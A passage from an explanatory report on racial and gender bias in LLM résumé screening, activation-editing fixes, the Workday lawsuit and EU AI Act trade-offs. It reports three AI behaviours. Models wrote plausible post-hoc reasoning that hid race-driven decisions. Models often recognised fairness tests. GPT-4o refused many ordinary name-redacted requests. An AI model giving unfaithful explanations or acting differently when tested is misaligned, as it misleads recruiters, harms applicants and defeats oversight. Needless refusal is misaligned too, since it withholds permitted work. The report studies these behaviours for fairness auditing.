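Earlier studies had found that such gaps disappeared when the prompt included a sentence telling the model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested this in more realistic conditions. They varied the names and pronouns on 111 real information technology résumés and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, the simplest being a reminder that discrimination is illegal.

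With a simple prompt, the racial gap was under 2 points in all four openly available models tested. Another prompt added an employer's name, its locations and a description of its culture copied from its public careers page. With Meta's description, the gap in one model, Mistral Small, rose from 2 points to 11. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking for brief reasoning before the answer removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told the model to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. The gaps reached as much as 12 points, always favoured black over white candidates and women over men, and were generally smaller for gender.

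The gaps stayed about the same size when Karvonen and Marks deleted the passages from Meta's careers page about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which might have explained the direction of the gaps. Descriptions of General Motors and the software company Palantir also produced gaps in the same direction, so the cause remains unclear.

Gaps of this size could matter legally. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) describes the four-fifths rule, under which American regulators see evidence of adverse impact when a group's selection rate is below 80 per cent of the majority group's. Mistral Small accepted about 40 per cent of candidates in the realistic setting. With an 11-point gap around that average, it would accept about 45 per cent of black candidates and 34 per cent of white ones, so the white rate would be about 76 per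 cent of the black rate. The rule as stated protects groups outside the majority, but a white applicant could make the same comparison.

The models were less fair than they had seemed because their fairness was not robust. Adding a paragraph about company culture changed how race affected the decision, even though the paragraph gave no reason to prefer one of two otherwise identical candidates. Amsterdam had a similar problem when a correction that worked on old applications failed on new ones. An employer that tests a model with a short prompt and then adds its own company description is using the model under conditions the employer has not tested. Nobody can test every combination of employer, job, instruction and résumé, so a remedy has to work in conditions its developers did not try.

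### Reasons that never mentioned race

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some researchers hope to catch bad behaviour by reading it. Karvonen and Marks used keywords and a second language model to search the reasoning in cases where decisions clearly differed by race or gender. They found no mention of either as a reason.

The researchers looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which its developer had trained to reason at greater length. In one setting it had a gap of 10 to 11 points, and its decisions on 63 résumés changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender. It never mentioned this in its reasoning about those résumés.

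One résumé described about 20 years of technical work, mostly military, and a degree in electrical engineering. When the résumé had the name Tamika Williams, the model listed the military background and the format as concerns, but judged the skills transferable and recommended an interview. When the name was Todd Baker, the model listed the same concerns and decided that the candidate might not be in the top 10 per cent. Either explanation would look reasonable to a recruiter who read it alone, and in real hiring there is no second version to reveal the inconsistency.

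This reasoning works like an unfaithful post-hoc explanation. It could persuade a recruiter to accept a bad decision, just as supporting details persuaded people to accept wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Karvonen and Marks suspect that written reasoning is more reliable on problems a model cannot solve without working through the steps. A model can easily accept or reject a résumé first and find a respectable reason afterwards, so their result is weaker evidence against monitoring a model's reasoning on tasks that require those steps, such as a long calculation.

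### Moving activations to a neutral midpoint

Karvonen and Marks then tried to remove information about race and gender from the model's internal calculations. At each layer, a language model represents text as a list of numbers, called an activation. Many concepts correspond roughly to a direction in the space of possible activations, so how far an activation lies along one direction may indicate whether the text is about a man or a woman.

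To find the direction for race, they ran the model on a separate set of artificial texts, some about white people and some about black people, and averaged the activations for each group. They subtracted one average from the other and divided each number by how much it normally varies. They then scaled the result to length 1, giving a direction u. An activation's position along this direction is v·u, which means multiplying the matching numbers in v and u and adding the results. The neutral midpoint, m, is halfway between the positions of the two group averages. The edit moves every activation to that midpoint:

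edited v = v − (v·u − m) × u

A real activation has thousands of numbers, but this invented example uses two. Suppose the average activation is (7, 5) for white people and (1, 1) for black people, and the two numbers normally vary by 2 and 1. The difference between the averages is (6, 4). Dividing by the usual variation gives (3, 4), and scaling that to length 1 gives u = (0.6, 0.8). The averages are then at positions 8.2 and 1.4 along u, so their midpoint m is 4.8.

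| Application | Activation | Position along u | Edited activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First résumé, white name | (5, 6) | 7.8 | (3.2, 3.6) |
| First résumé, black name | (2, 2) | 2.8 | (3.2, 3.6) |
| Second résumé, white name | (8, 2) | 6.4 | (7.04, 0.72) |

In the first row, the activation is 3 units past the midpoint, so the edit subtracts 3 × (0.6, 0.8), or (1.8, 2.4). The two versions of the first résumé now have the same activation, and the model can no longer treat them differently. The second résumé still differs from the first, so the model can still compare qualifications. In a real model, the two versions also differ slightly in other directions, which may be why small gaps remained. Karvonen and Marks made the edit for race and gender together, at every layer and for every word or part of a word.

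A simpler edit would set the position to zero, which would turn (5, 6) into (0.32, −0.24) in the example. The group averages are at positions 1.4 and 8.2, so position 0 is outside that range and may be unlike anything the model usually processes. When Karvonen and Marks tried this on Google's Gemma-3 models, the models stopped producing valid answers.

The midpoint edit cut the gaps in all four open models, usually to below 1 point and always to below 2.5. The directions came from artificial texts, but the edit worked on real résumés and with different employers, which is better evidence of robustness than success on more artificial texts would have been.

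### Finding the cause of a gap

In another test, Karvonen and Marks removed the names from the résumés and added a line saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are in the same two cities but have mostly white students. Models favoured candidates from the historically black colleges, and the edit for race removed most of this gap. Since the researchers had derived that edit without using colleges, the models had probably inferred race from the college and used it, rather than responding mainly to the college's prestige or academic focus.

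Unlike the models' written reasons, the edit could settle this, because it changed a suspected cause inside the model and the decisions changed too. But it shows only that a particular direction mattered, not what else influenced a decision, and researchers have to know which characteristic to look for. Karvonen and Marks covered only two racial groups and two genders, and did not study age or disability.

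Another limitation is that editing activations requires access to the model's weights, so an employer that uses GPT-4o over the internet cannot do it, though OpenAI could. Karvonen and Marks tested the edit only on open models.

### What the edit cost

To see whether the edit damaged the models' general abilities, Karvonen and Marks used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

| Model | Score before | Score after | Loss |
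|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% | 0.10 points |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% | 0.48 points |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% | 1.11 points |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% | 3.71 points |

Mistral Small's score on this exam barely dropped, while its bias fell by a large amount. The smaller Gemma-3 model's score dropped enough that a developer might prefer to start from a different model. Karvonen and Marks suggest that Gemma-3 is more sensitive because its activations are unusually large.

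The edit sometimes changed how many candidates a model accepted. With simple prompts, acceptance rates moved by at most 1.8 points, but in the realistic setting Gemma-3 12B's rate rose from 53.5 to 67 per cent. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't be the whole explanation. If the gap between racial groups was at most 12 points, even the favoured group started at no more than about 60 per cent, so the edit seems to have made this model more lenient towards everyone. An employer with a fixed number of interviews would have to adjust for the higher acceptance rate. The exam also does not test whether a model picks good employees, and nobody has checked whether the additional candidates were any good.

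### A change of direction after 2023

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a much larger audit of 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They created four pairs of invented candidates for each of 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs, or 24,024 pairs per model. They gave the model the employer, job title, location and date, and asked for a one-word decision on whether to call the candidate.

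| Model | Released | Gap | Group favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 2.12 points | White |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 0.61 points | Black |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 3.01 points | Black |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | 0.16 points | No clear difference |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 0.14 points | No clear difference |

GPT-3.5's gap was slightly larger than the 1.6 points that a field experiment had found among human recruiters at 108 large American companies. None of the 13 later models clearly favoured white names. Seven favoured black names even after a correction for the number of models tested, and six showed no clear difference. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 other models tested for gender bias favoured women.

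Gao and colleagues suggest that early models copied the patterns in their training text, that later training against discrimination overcorrected, and that the newest methods are closer to neutral. This is plausible, but only one of their models dates from 2023. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) tested several other models from about that time, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, and found that they were generally more likely to hire women. At least for gender, the change may depend less on the year than Gao and colleagues' results suggest.

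Names can also change many decisions even when the gap is small. The name altered Llama-3.1-8B's decision in 3,643 pairs, about 15 per cent of the total. The reported gap implies that roughly 2,180 of those changes favoured the black candidate and 1,460 the white one. Equalising the two numbers would close the gap, but one applicant in seven would still get a different answer under another name. Some of these changes may be random, because models do not always give the same answer twice even at their most predictable setting, but a tool this unstable is poor at screening applicants whichever group it favours.

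### An audit that found almost no bias

Three months later, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) reported a very different result. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency medicine to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when scoring them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether this reversal also occurred in other kinds of decision.

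The study included 36 planned comparisons, one for each combination of four demographic groups, three kinds of decision and three ways of asking (a score, a yes or no, and a ranking of four people). At the usual 5 per cent threshold, 36 tests would produce about two apparent findings by chance alone, so the study applied a stricter standard to the whole set, which no comparison met. In hiring, the models shortlisted 56 per cent of candidates. The rates for black and white names differed by 0.2 percentage points on average, and the interval around that estimate excludes differences much larger than half a point. Black names scored 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, but this difference did not meet the stricter standard.

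The order in which candidates were listed affected their ranking about as much as any demographic trait did. Being listed first raised a candidate by about 0.11 of a place. In standardised units, this was nearly twice the largest demographic effect, although the difference was within the margin of error. Employers can easily deal with this by shuffling the list and asking the model more than once.

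Models might also show less bias because they recognise a test. When four candidates were identical except for their names, the models always ranked them equal. Asked what the request was for, they called it a test of fairness or bias 89 per cent of the time. However, the models also ranked candidates equal when they differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, which weakens the evidence that they were concealing bias. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore disguised the test by giving the candidates different qualifications and rotating the names between them. The models then mentioned a fairness test unprompted only 2 per cent of the time, and the rankings still showed no clear bias.

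The researchers tested whether their method could find bias by adding artificial disparities of known size to the medical rankings. It reliably recovered the larger ones but not the smallest, so modest biases may have gone unnoticed. For hiring, they could rule out a ranking penalty as large as the one in the charity study, but they couldn't for lending or medicine. The audit used only 12 profiles for each kind of decision.

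### Whether the audits contradict one another

The three audits asked models about race in different circumstances.

| Audit | Information about the employer | Gap between black and white names |
|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and Marks, simple prompt | None | Under 2 points in open models |
| Karvonen and Marks, realistic prompt | Culture, locations, sometimes strict selection | Up to 12 points |
| Gao and colleagues, models after 2023 | Name, job title, location | 0.1 to 3 points |
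| Vohra and Ravikiran | Minimal prompt | 0.2 points on average |

Vohra and Ravikiran's result agrees well with that of the simple test in the first row. They did not add a page about company culture or tell the model to reject nearly everyone, so their result doesn't show whether newer models would pass the harder test. Repeating Karvonen and Marks's realistic prompts on the models of late 2026 would be the most useful next experiment.

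The conflict with Gao and colleagues is also smaller than it looks. Both audits included Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, for which Gao and colleagues found a gap of 1.04 points in favour of black names. If the other four models in Vohra and Ravikiran's audit had no gap, a one-point gap in Qwen would raise the average by only 0.2 points, which is just within that audit's margin of error. An average over several models can miss a bias in one of them, which matters because an employer usually uses only one.

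Together, the audits suggest that racial gaps in recent models are small under plain conditions but can become large under others. They don't establish how often real employers create those conditions. Karvonen and Marks left out the detailed job descriptions that any real employer would include, and these might make the gaps larger or smaller.

### Pay, job advertisements and removing names

Whether a model appears to favour women or men also depends on which decision a study measures. Gerszberg and colleagues found that models were about 14 per cent more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, but most of the models offered her less money. Across all industries, the pay difference was under 3 cents in the dollar.

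Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues found the same pattern in salary estimates in November (*Before a Human Reads the Name*, 2026). They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five models, most of them fairly old, to estimate a salary in the role of either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. The average estimate was higher for the male version in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98 to 2.82 per cent. The researchers had changed the wording as well as the names, describing men with words like "decisive" and women with words like "empathetic". When they tested the wording and the gender markers separately on a sample of 300 résumés, the male-typed wording raised the estimate in every case, while a male name, title and pronouns raised it in only four of eight. Removing names would therefore not fix the part of the gap that comes from how people describe themselves.

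The wording of the advertisement may matter too. Kitahara and Yamaguchi tested six small open models and found that they gave non-white candidates much lower scores when an advertisement used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit". The models also scored women lower for jobs advertised in competitive, dominant language, although those advertisements also had different job titles. Karvonen and Marks found bias in the opposite direction. The two studies differ in many ways, including that Kitahara and Yamaguchi stated each candidate's race or gender outright, so it would be unwise to assume that language models generally favour black or female applicants.

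Simple remedies have had mixed results. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested five models on 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format. The models scored women 0.16 points higher than men on a ten-point scale. Telling the models to ignore the candidate's name and gender did not meaningfully change this gap, but removing the name eliminated nearly all of it. However, GPT-4o refused 42 per cent of the requests in which a privacy filter had replaced the name with a placeholder. Employers should probably try removing names first, because it is cheap and does not require access to the model's weights. But Karvonen and Marks's experiment with colleges shows that a model can still infer race from the rest of the résumé.

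### The Workday lawsuit

A California court is considering whether a company that sells screening software can be liable for discrimination. Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its system and that every employer rejected him. His résumé lists Morehouse College, which the plaintiffs say could have revealed his race, as Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*.

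Karvonen and Marks used the same college in their test, so their result makes it more plausible that software could infer race from an applicant's college. It is not evidence that Workday's software did, because they tested general-purpose language models. Those models favoured the candidates from Morehouse and Howard.

The legal claim also concerns a kind of discrimination that a paired-résumé audit cannot measure. Judge Rita Lin had dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the case continue on disparate impact, as Dorrian reports in *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that looks neutral harms one group more than others. Suppose a tool rejects everyone with a year-long gap in employment, and 20 per cent of disabled applicants have such a gap, compared with 5 per cent of other applicants. The tool would reject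 disabled applicants four times as often. An audit that changed only the name on a résumé would find no bias, because both versions would contain the same gap.

One of the surviving claims resembles this example. In June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss an allegation that Workday's software uses signs of disability, such as gaps in employment (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Workday replied that its technology looks only at job qualifications. Both statements could be true, since an employment history is a qualification that can also reveal an illness. Lin also allowed claims under California law and dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants. In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that allowed the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

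The plaintiffs asked in September for permission to sue on behalf of everyone affected. On 10 November, Workday opposed this and asked the court to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's arguments that employers make the decisions, that each chooses which features to switch on, and that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the people in the group. The plaintiffs describe the same rejection or silence from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not.

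That comparison is a fair reply to anyone who infers bias from rejections alone, but showing that the features made no difference would require rejection rates, not individual accounts. The argument that employers make the decisions is weaker as a point about fairness, whatever its legal force. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 people screened résumés with help from a simulated AI. Participants followed its recommendations up to 90 per cent of the time, even when it was moderately biased.

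Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, and the court has not yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone. Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data obtained in the case do not include it. Without applicants' ages, it is hard to show whether a tool rejects older people more often. Amsterdam left gender and nationality out of its model but could look them up afterwards, which is how it found the bias.

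## The EU AI Act: how a law handles conflicting requirements

In his lawsuit, Mobley asks a court to judge screening software years after employers began using it. The EU AI Act instead sets rules that developers must follow before they sell such software. For uses it classes as high-risk, including recruitment, it requires accuracy, robustness, transparency, human oversight and checks for bias, and it recognises that these duties can interfere with one another. But it does not rank them or set numerical limits, so the developer usually decides how to balance them. The EU has postponed these duties, which will not apply to recruitment tools until 2 December 2027.

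### The expert group's procedure for trade-offs

The law grew out of voluntary guidelines. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, set up an independent expert group in June 2018 and asked it to write them, as Smuha (2019) recounts in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019, with seven requirements:

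- oversight by people, who stay free to make their own decisions
- safety and technical robustness
- protection of privacy and careful handling of data
- transparency
- fairness, including diversity and the absence of discrimination
- the well-being of society and the environment
- accountability

According to Inside Privacy's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, the final guidelines explain more fully than the draft how to reconcile competing requirements. Developers should identify the interests and values at stake, state the trade-off openly, and assess its risk to ethical principles and fundamental rights. They should give reasons for their decision, document it and keep reviewing it. If no trade-off is ethically acceptable, they should not go ahead with the system in that form. The working group also ruled out trading off some rights, such as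 human dignity.

Amsterdam followed much of this procedure with Smart Check. It chose a measure of fairness, gave its reasons, kept records that journalists could examine, and stopped when it could not rule out discrimination. But 20 months earlier, the Participation Council had told the city to stop, and the guidelines do not specify whose judgement counts in such a disagreement.

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit, points out in *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework* that definitions of fairness conflict, so decisions based on statistical predictions will always be unfair in some way. It also asks what would count as untrustworthy AI and what legal consequences would follow, although voluntary guidelines could not impose any.

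### What became law

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the Act made some of the ethical principles legally binding for high-risk systems. Most duties fall on the provider, which develops the system; the deployer, which uses it, has fewer. The table quotes the standards in the main articles, using the current text in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*.

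| Article | Subject | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | Remaining risk "judged to be acceptable" |
| 10 | Data and bias | "Appropriate measures" against bias; data free of errors "to the best extent possible" |
| 13 | Transparency | "Sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret outputs |
| 14 | Human oversight | "Commensurate with the risks" |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | An "appropriate level"; "as resilient as possible" to errors |

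Article 9 requires providers to manage risks throughout a system's life. They must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, remove or reduce them through design as far as technically feasible, and control those that remain. They must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Before release, they must test the system against metrics and thresholds defined in advance.

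The same article contains the Act's main provision on conflicts. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires providers to consider how the requirements interact, with the aim of "achieving an appropriate balance in implementing the measures to fulfil those requirements".

Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and to take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. They have to be especially careful when a system's outputs influence its future inputs. This applies to a welfare model that chooses whom to investigate if the city later trains it on those investigations.

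Article 13 requires more information about accuracy and robustness than about fairness or explainability. The instructions for deployers must include the system's levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but they must cover its performance for specific groups only "when appropriate" and its ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable". The Act does not require interpretable models, nor does it adopt Rudin's milder proposal that providers of opaque models report how accurate an interpretable one would be.

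Article 14 requires providers to enable the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, override it, stop it and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. This requirement can conflict with the duty to explain. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, supporting detail made wrong answers more persuasive, so a provider that adds explanations to satisfy another article could make oversight worse.

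Article 15 treats adversarial examples as a matter of cybersecurity. Training a model to resist them can lower its accuracy on ordinary inputs, by about ten points for Yang and colleagues' image classifier. The Act requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy but does not specify how large a loss this allows. The acceptable loss presumably depends on the use, since someone trying to pass a border check has more reason to fool a classifier than someone sorting medical scans.

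### Who decides when duties collide

Under the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the text as adopted, the provider makes the first decision about conflicting requirements. It should document and explain its choice of risk measures and, when relevant, involve experts and outside stakeholders. Its technical documentation must record any trade-offs made in meeting the requirements. Two of the expert group's steps, stating a trade-off and documenting it, thus became law. The group's instruction not to go ahead became law less directly, through a ban on selling high-risk systems whose remaining risk is unacceptable.

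These rules are probably more useful for excluding bad options than for choosing between good ones. A provider would struggle to show that it had reduced risk as far as technically feasible if it chose a model below the Pareto frontier when it could have chosen a fairer one that was no less accurate or robust. But if two models are on the frontier, one more accurate and the other fairer, the provider could argue that either strikes an "appropriate balance".

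*Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting acceptable risk using an older principle from safety regulation, that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this principle, companies keep adding precautions until the next one would cost far more than the harm it prevents. If an extra test costs €20,000 and prevents 100 wrongful rejections, it costs €200 per rejection prevented, which a provider could hardly call unreasonable. The principle is less useful when reducing one risk increases another. Amsterdam's reweighting narrowed the gap between nationalities but widened the one between parents and other people, and comparing harms with costs in euros could not show whether that was an improvement.

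For most high-risk uses, including recruitment, the provider assesses its own compliance. Among the uses the Act lists as high-risk in themselves, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can need an outside assessor. National authorities can investigate later, and the Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for breaches of these duties. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain a provider's documents through those authorities.

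Article 9 is also narrower than the public debate about such systems. It covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, so it would not have resolved the Participation Council's objection to scoring welfare applicants at all. Other parts of the Act address that objection more directly by banning some uses and requiring public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it.

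### Measuring bias in a recruitment tool

The duty to look for bias can conflict with privacy, as a recruitment tool shows. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) gives an example with 100 applicants from each of two groups, with 50 qualified in the first group and 20 in the second. The next table assumes that the groups are an ethnic majority and minority. The tool recommends 80 per cent of qualified applicants and 10 per cent of unqualified ones in each group.

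| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified and recommended | 40 | 16 |
| Unqualified and recommended | 5 | 8 |
| Total recommended | 45 | 24 |
| Share of recommendations that are correct | 89% | 67% |

The tool is fair in the sense that it makes each kind of error at the same rate in both groups. But it recommends almost twice as many majority applicants, and its recommendations of minority applicants are less reliable. The Act does not specify which of these comparisons matters.

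A provider can't fill in either column without knowing who belongs to the minority. EU data protection law specially protects information about ethnicity, health, religion and some other characteristics, though not sex or age. The provider could therefore compare men and women fairly easily, but needs a specific legal basis to compare ethnic groups.

Article 4a of the Act provides one. It allows a provider to process specially protected data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, under these conditions:

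- Other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, would not do the job.
- The provider limits reuse of the data and applies strong security, such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the provider documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
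- Its records explain why it needed the data.

The first condition is the hardest to apply. Paired résumés can reveal direct discrimination without data on anyone's real ethnicity, but they miss indirect discrimination, such as a rule against employment gaps that mostly excludes one group. The provider probably needs data on real applicants to detect this.

The provider may need ethnicity data from many applicants. With only 20 qualified minority applicants, the measured 80 per cent has a margin of error of about 18 points. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 256 qualified minority applicants, or 1,280 minority applicants if one in five is qualified. If the minority makes up a tenth of all applicants, the provider would have to ask nearly 13,000 people about their ethnicity. Somebody would also have to determine which of the rejected applicants were qualified.

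The ban on sharing the data also makes outside checks harder, though Amsterdam's arrangement with journalists seems compatible with it because the city released only totals. The duty to delete the data is less suited to a case like Amsterdam's, where a different bias appeared after the city corrected the first. A provider in that position would have to collect the data again.

Until 2026, this legal basis covered only providers of high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended it to deployers and to other AI systems. Employers can now use it to check software they have bought, but Article 4a does not require them to.

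### What applies in December 2026

The Omnibus, which the EU adopted on 8 July 2026, changed the timetable more than the requirements. It did not change the wording of Article 9. The dates below come from the Omnibus and from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

| Date | Rules taking effect |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first bans |
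| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk uses such as recruitment, credit and welfare |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI in products that EU safety law already regulates |

The duties for recruitment tools were originally due on 2 August 2026, so the delay is 16 months. Article 4a already applies, so providers may collect sensitive data to check for bias well before Article 10 requires that check.

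If a provider puts a tool on the market before the deadline, the duties apply to it, and to new copies of it, only after a significant change to its design. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but a private employer could keep using an unchanged recruitment tool indefinitely. This gives providers a reason to launch early, and perhaps to avoid a redesign that would make an old tool fairer. Existing laws against discrimination still apply to these older tools.

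Napolitano reports that equality bodies in the Netherlands and France found Facebook's delivery of job advertisements discriminatory in 2025. An investigation by the campaign group Global Witness led to the cases. In France, Facebook showed advertisements for preschool teachers to women 93 per cent of the time and those for mechanics to women 6 per cent of the time, although the advertisers had not targeted either sex. Meta replied that its algorithms aim to reach the people most interested in an advertisement. This defence is performance-driven because it treats success in predicting interest as enough to justify the result.

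### The standards that will define "fair"

Technical standards will make the Act's general requirements more specific. Two private European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write them at the Commission's request. If the Commission approves a standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, providers that follow it are presumed to comply with the part of the law it covers.

CEN and CENELEC missed the original April 2025 deadline for the standards and the one that replaced it. Only one standard has been cited so far, on 14 October 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers how a provider organises and documents its work. CEN-CENELEC's draft on cybersecurity, *prEN 18282*, is listed for publication in January 2027, and its draft on logging, *prEN 18229-1*, in May 2027.

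The draft on bias, prEN 18283, opened for public comment in October 2026. According to Napolitano, it acknowledges that a system cannot do best on every measure of fairness at once. It tells providers to identify the groups at risk, choose and justify a measure for each risk, and set how much error they will tolerate before they begin testing. They record all this in a "bias profile". In the tests, the burden of proof is on the provider to show that its system is acceptable.

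Fixing the measure in advance prevents the provider in the recruitment example from calculating all four comparisons and reporting the two that came out equal. But a provider often knows which measure its product will do well on, so it can still choose that one. The burden of proof also has the side effect that the provider would have to collect sensitive data on more applicants, because nobody could show that a gap was under five points with only 20 qualified minority applicants.

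The draft requires tests of a system's data and outputs, but only recommends tests of its real-world outcomes. Amsterdam didn't find its model's second bias until the model was in live use, and a recommendation alone might not have led the city to check for it.

There may be little time to change the draft. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided that delayed AI standards could skip the usual final vote if the consultation went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure. When they skip the vote, they leave any comments for the next version, so critics of the bias standard's approach to fairness may have to wait. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the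 Commission to make the secretive process more open.

### The voluntary American approach

In the United States, the closest equivalent is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST doesn't prescribe how much risk is tolerable, but says that if a system presents unacceptable risks, development should stop safely until the developer can manage them.

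The EU AI Act is law and NIST's framework is voluntary, but they handle trade-offs in fairly similar ways. Both leave the first decision to the developer and call for reasons. The Act also makes records compulsory, lets authorities demand them, and provides for fines. An American company can ignore NIST's framework unless a customer or another law requires it.

Voluntary guidance is also easier for a government to change. In *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. The EU needed its Parliament and its member states' governments to agree before it could postpone the Act's duties, though both did.

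In September 2026 President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters (December 2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The commitment to hire outside auditors is stricter than the Act, which will let providers of recruitment tools assess themselves even after 2027. But it covers six companies, not every developer of software for hiring or lending, and competition may make their restraint hard to sustain.

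### The cost of compliance

In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked the EU to pause the Act for two years. The Omnibus accepts part of their case. Its preamble says that delays in producing standards and setting up national authorities had made the burden heavier than expected, and that keeping the original date risked raising costs significantly.

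The Commission's 2021 proposal estimated that meeting the requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average high-risk system priced at €170,000, and that verification would add another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of 5 to 9 per cent of the price. The estimate did not include the revenue a provider loses if a fairer or more robust product is less accurate or arrives later, so it probably understates the cost where requirements conflict. A fixed cost is also a heavier burden for a small company than for a large one.

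Defenders of the Act can reply that part of the burden came from uncertainty, which finished standards would reduce without weakening the duties. The Omnibus also lets smaller companies use simpler documentation. And the companies' figures leave out harm to others, such as applicants whom a biased tool rejects. The EU says its changes do not reduce protection, but this is hard to accept when a 16-month delay lets employers use tools that nobody has had to check under the Act. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that civil society groups urged EU leaders in November to back full enforcement.

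### Whether acceptable risk is the same as trustworthiness

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) make a more basic criticism in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act*. They argue that the EU wrongly equates trustworthy AI with AI whose risks are acceptable. A patient may accept a drug with serious side effects because the alternative is worse, without trusting the company that makes it. People can also trust an institution to different degrees and for reasons unrelated to any product, whereas a system is either lawful to sell or not. After reviewing research on trust in AI in the public sector, they conclude that it is uncertain whether the EU will succeed in creating trust this way.

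The Amsterdam case supports part of this criticism. The council of welfare recipients would probably have rejected even an accurate and unbiased model, so a certificate of acceptable risk would not have won its trust. However, the criticism applies more to what the EU promises than to what the Act requires. A duty to test for bias can protect an applicant who has never heard of the Act and trusts neither the employer nor the software. If the aim is trustworthiness rather than trust, the better questions are whether "acceptable" risk is a high enough standard and who should judge it.

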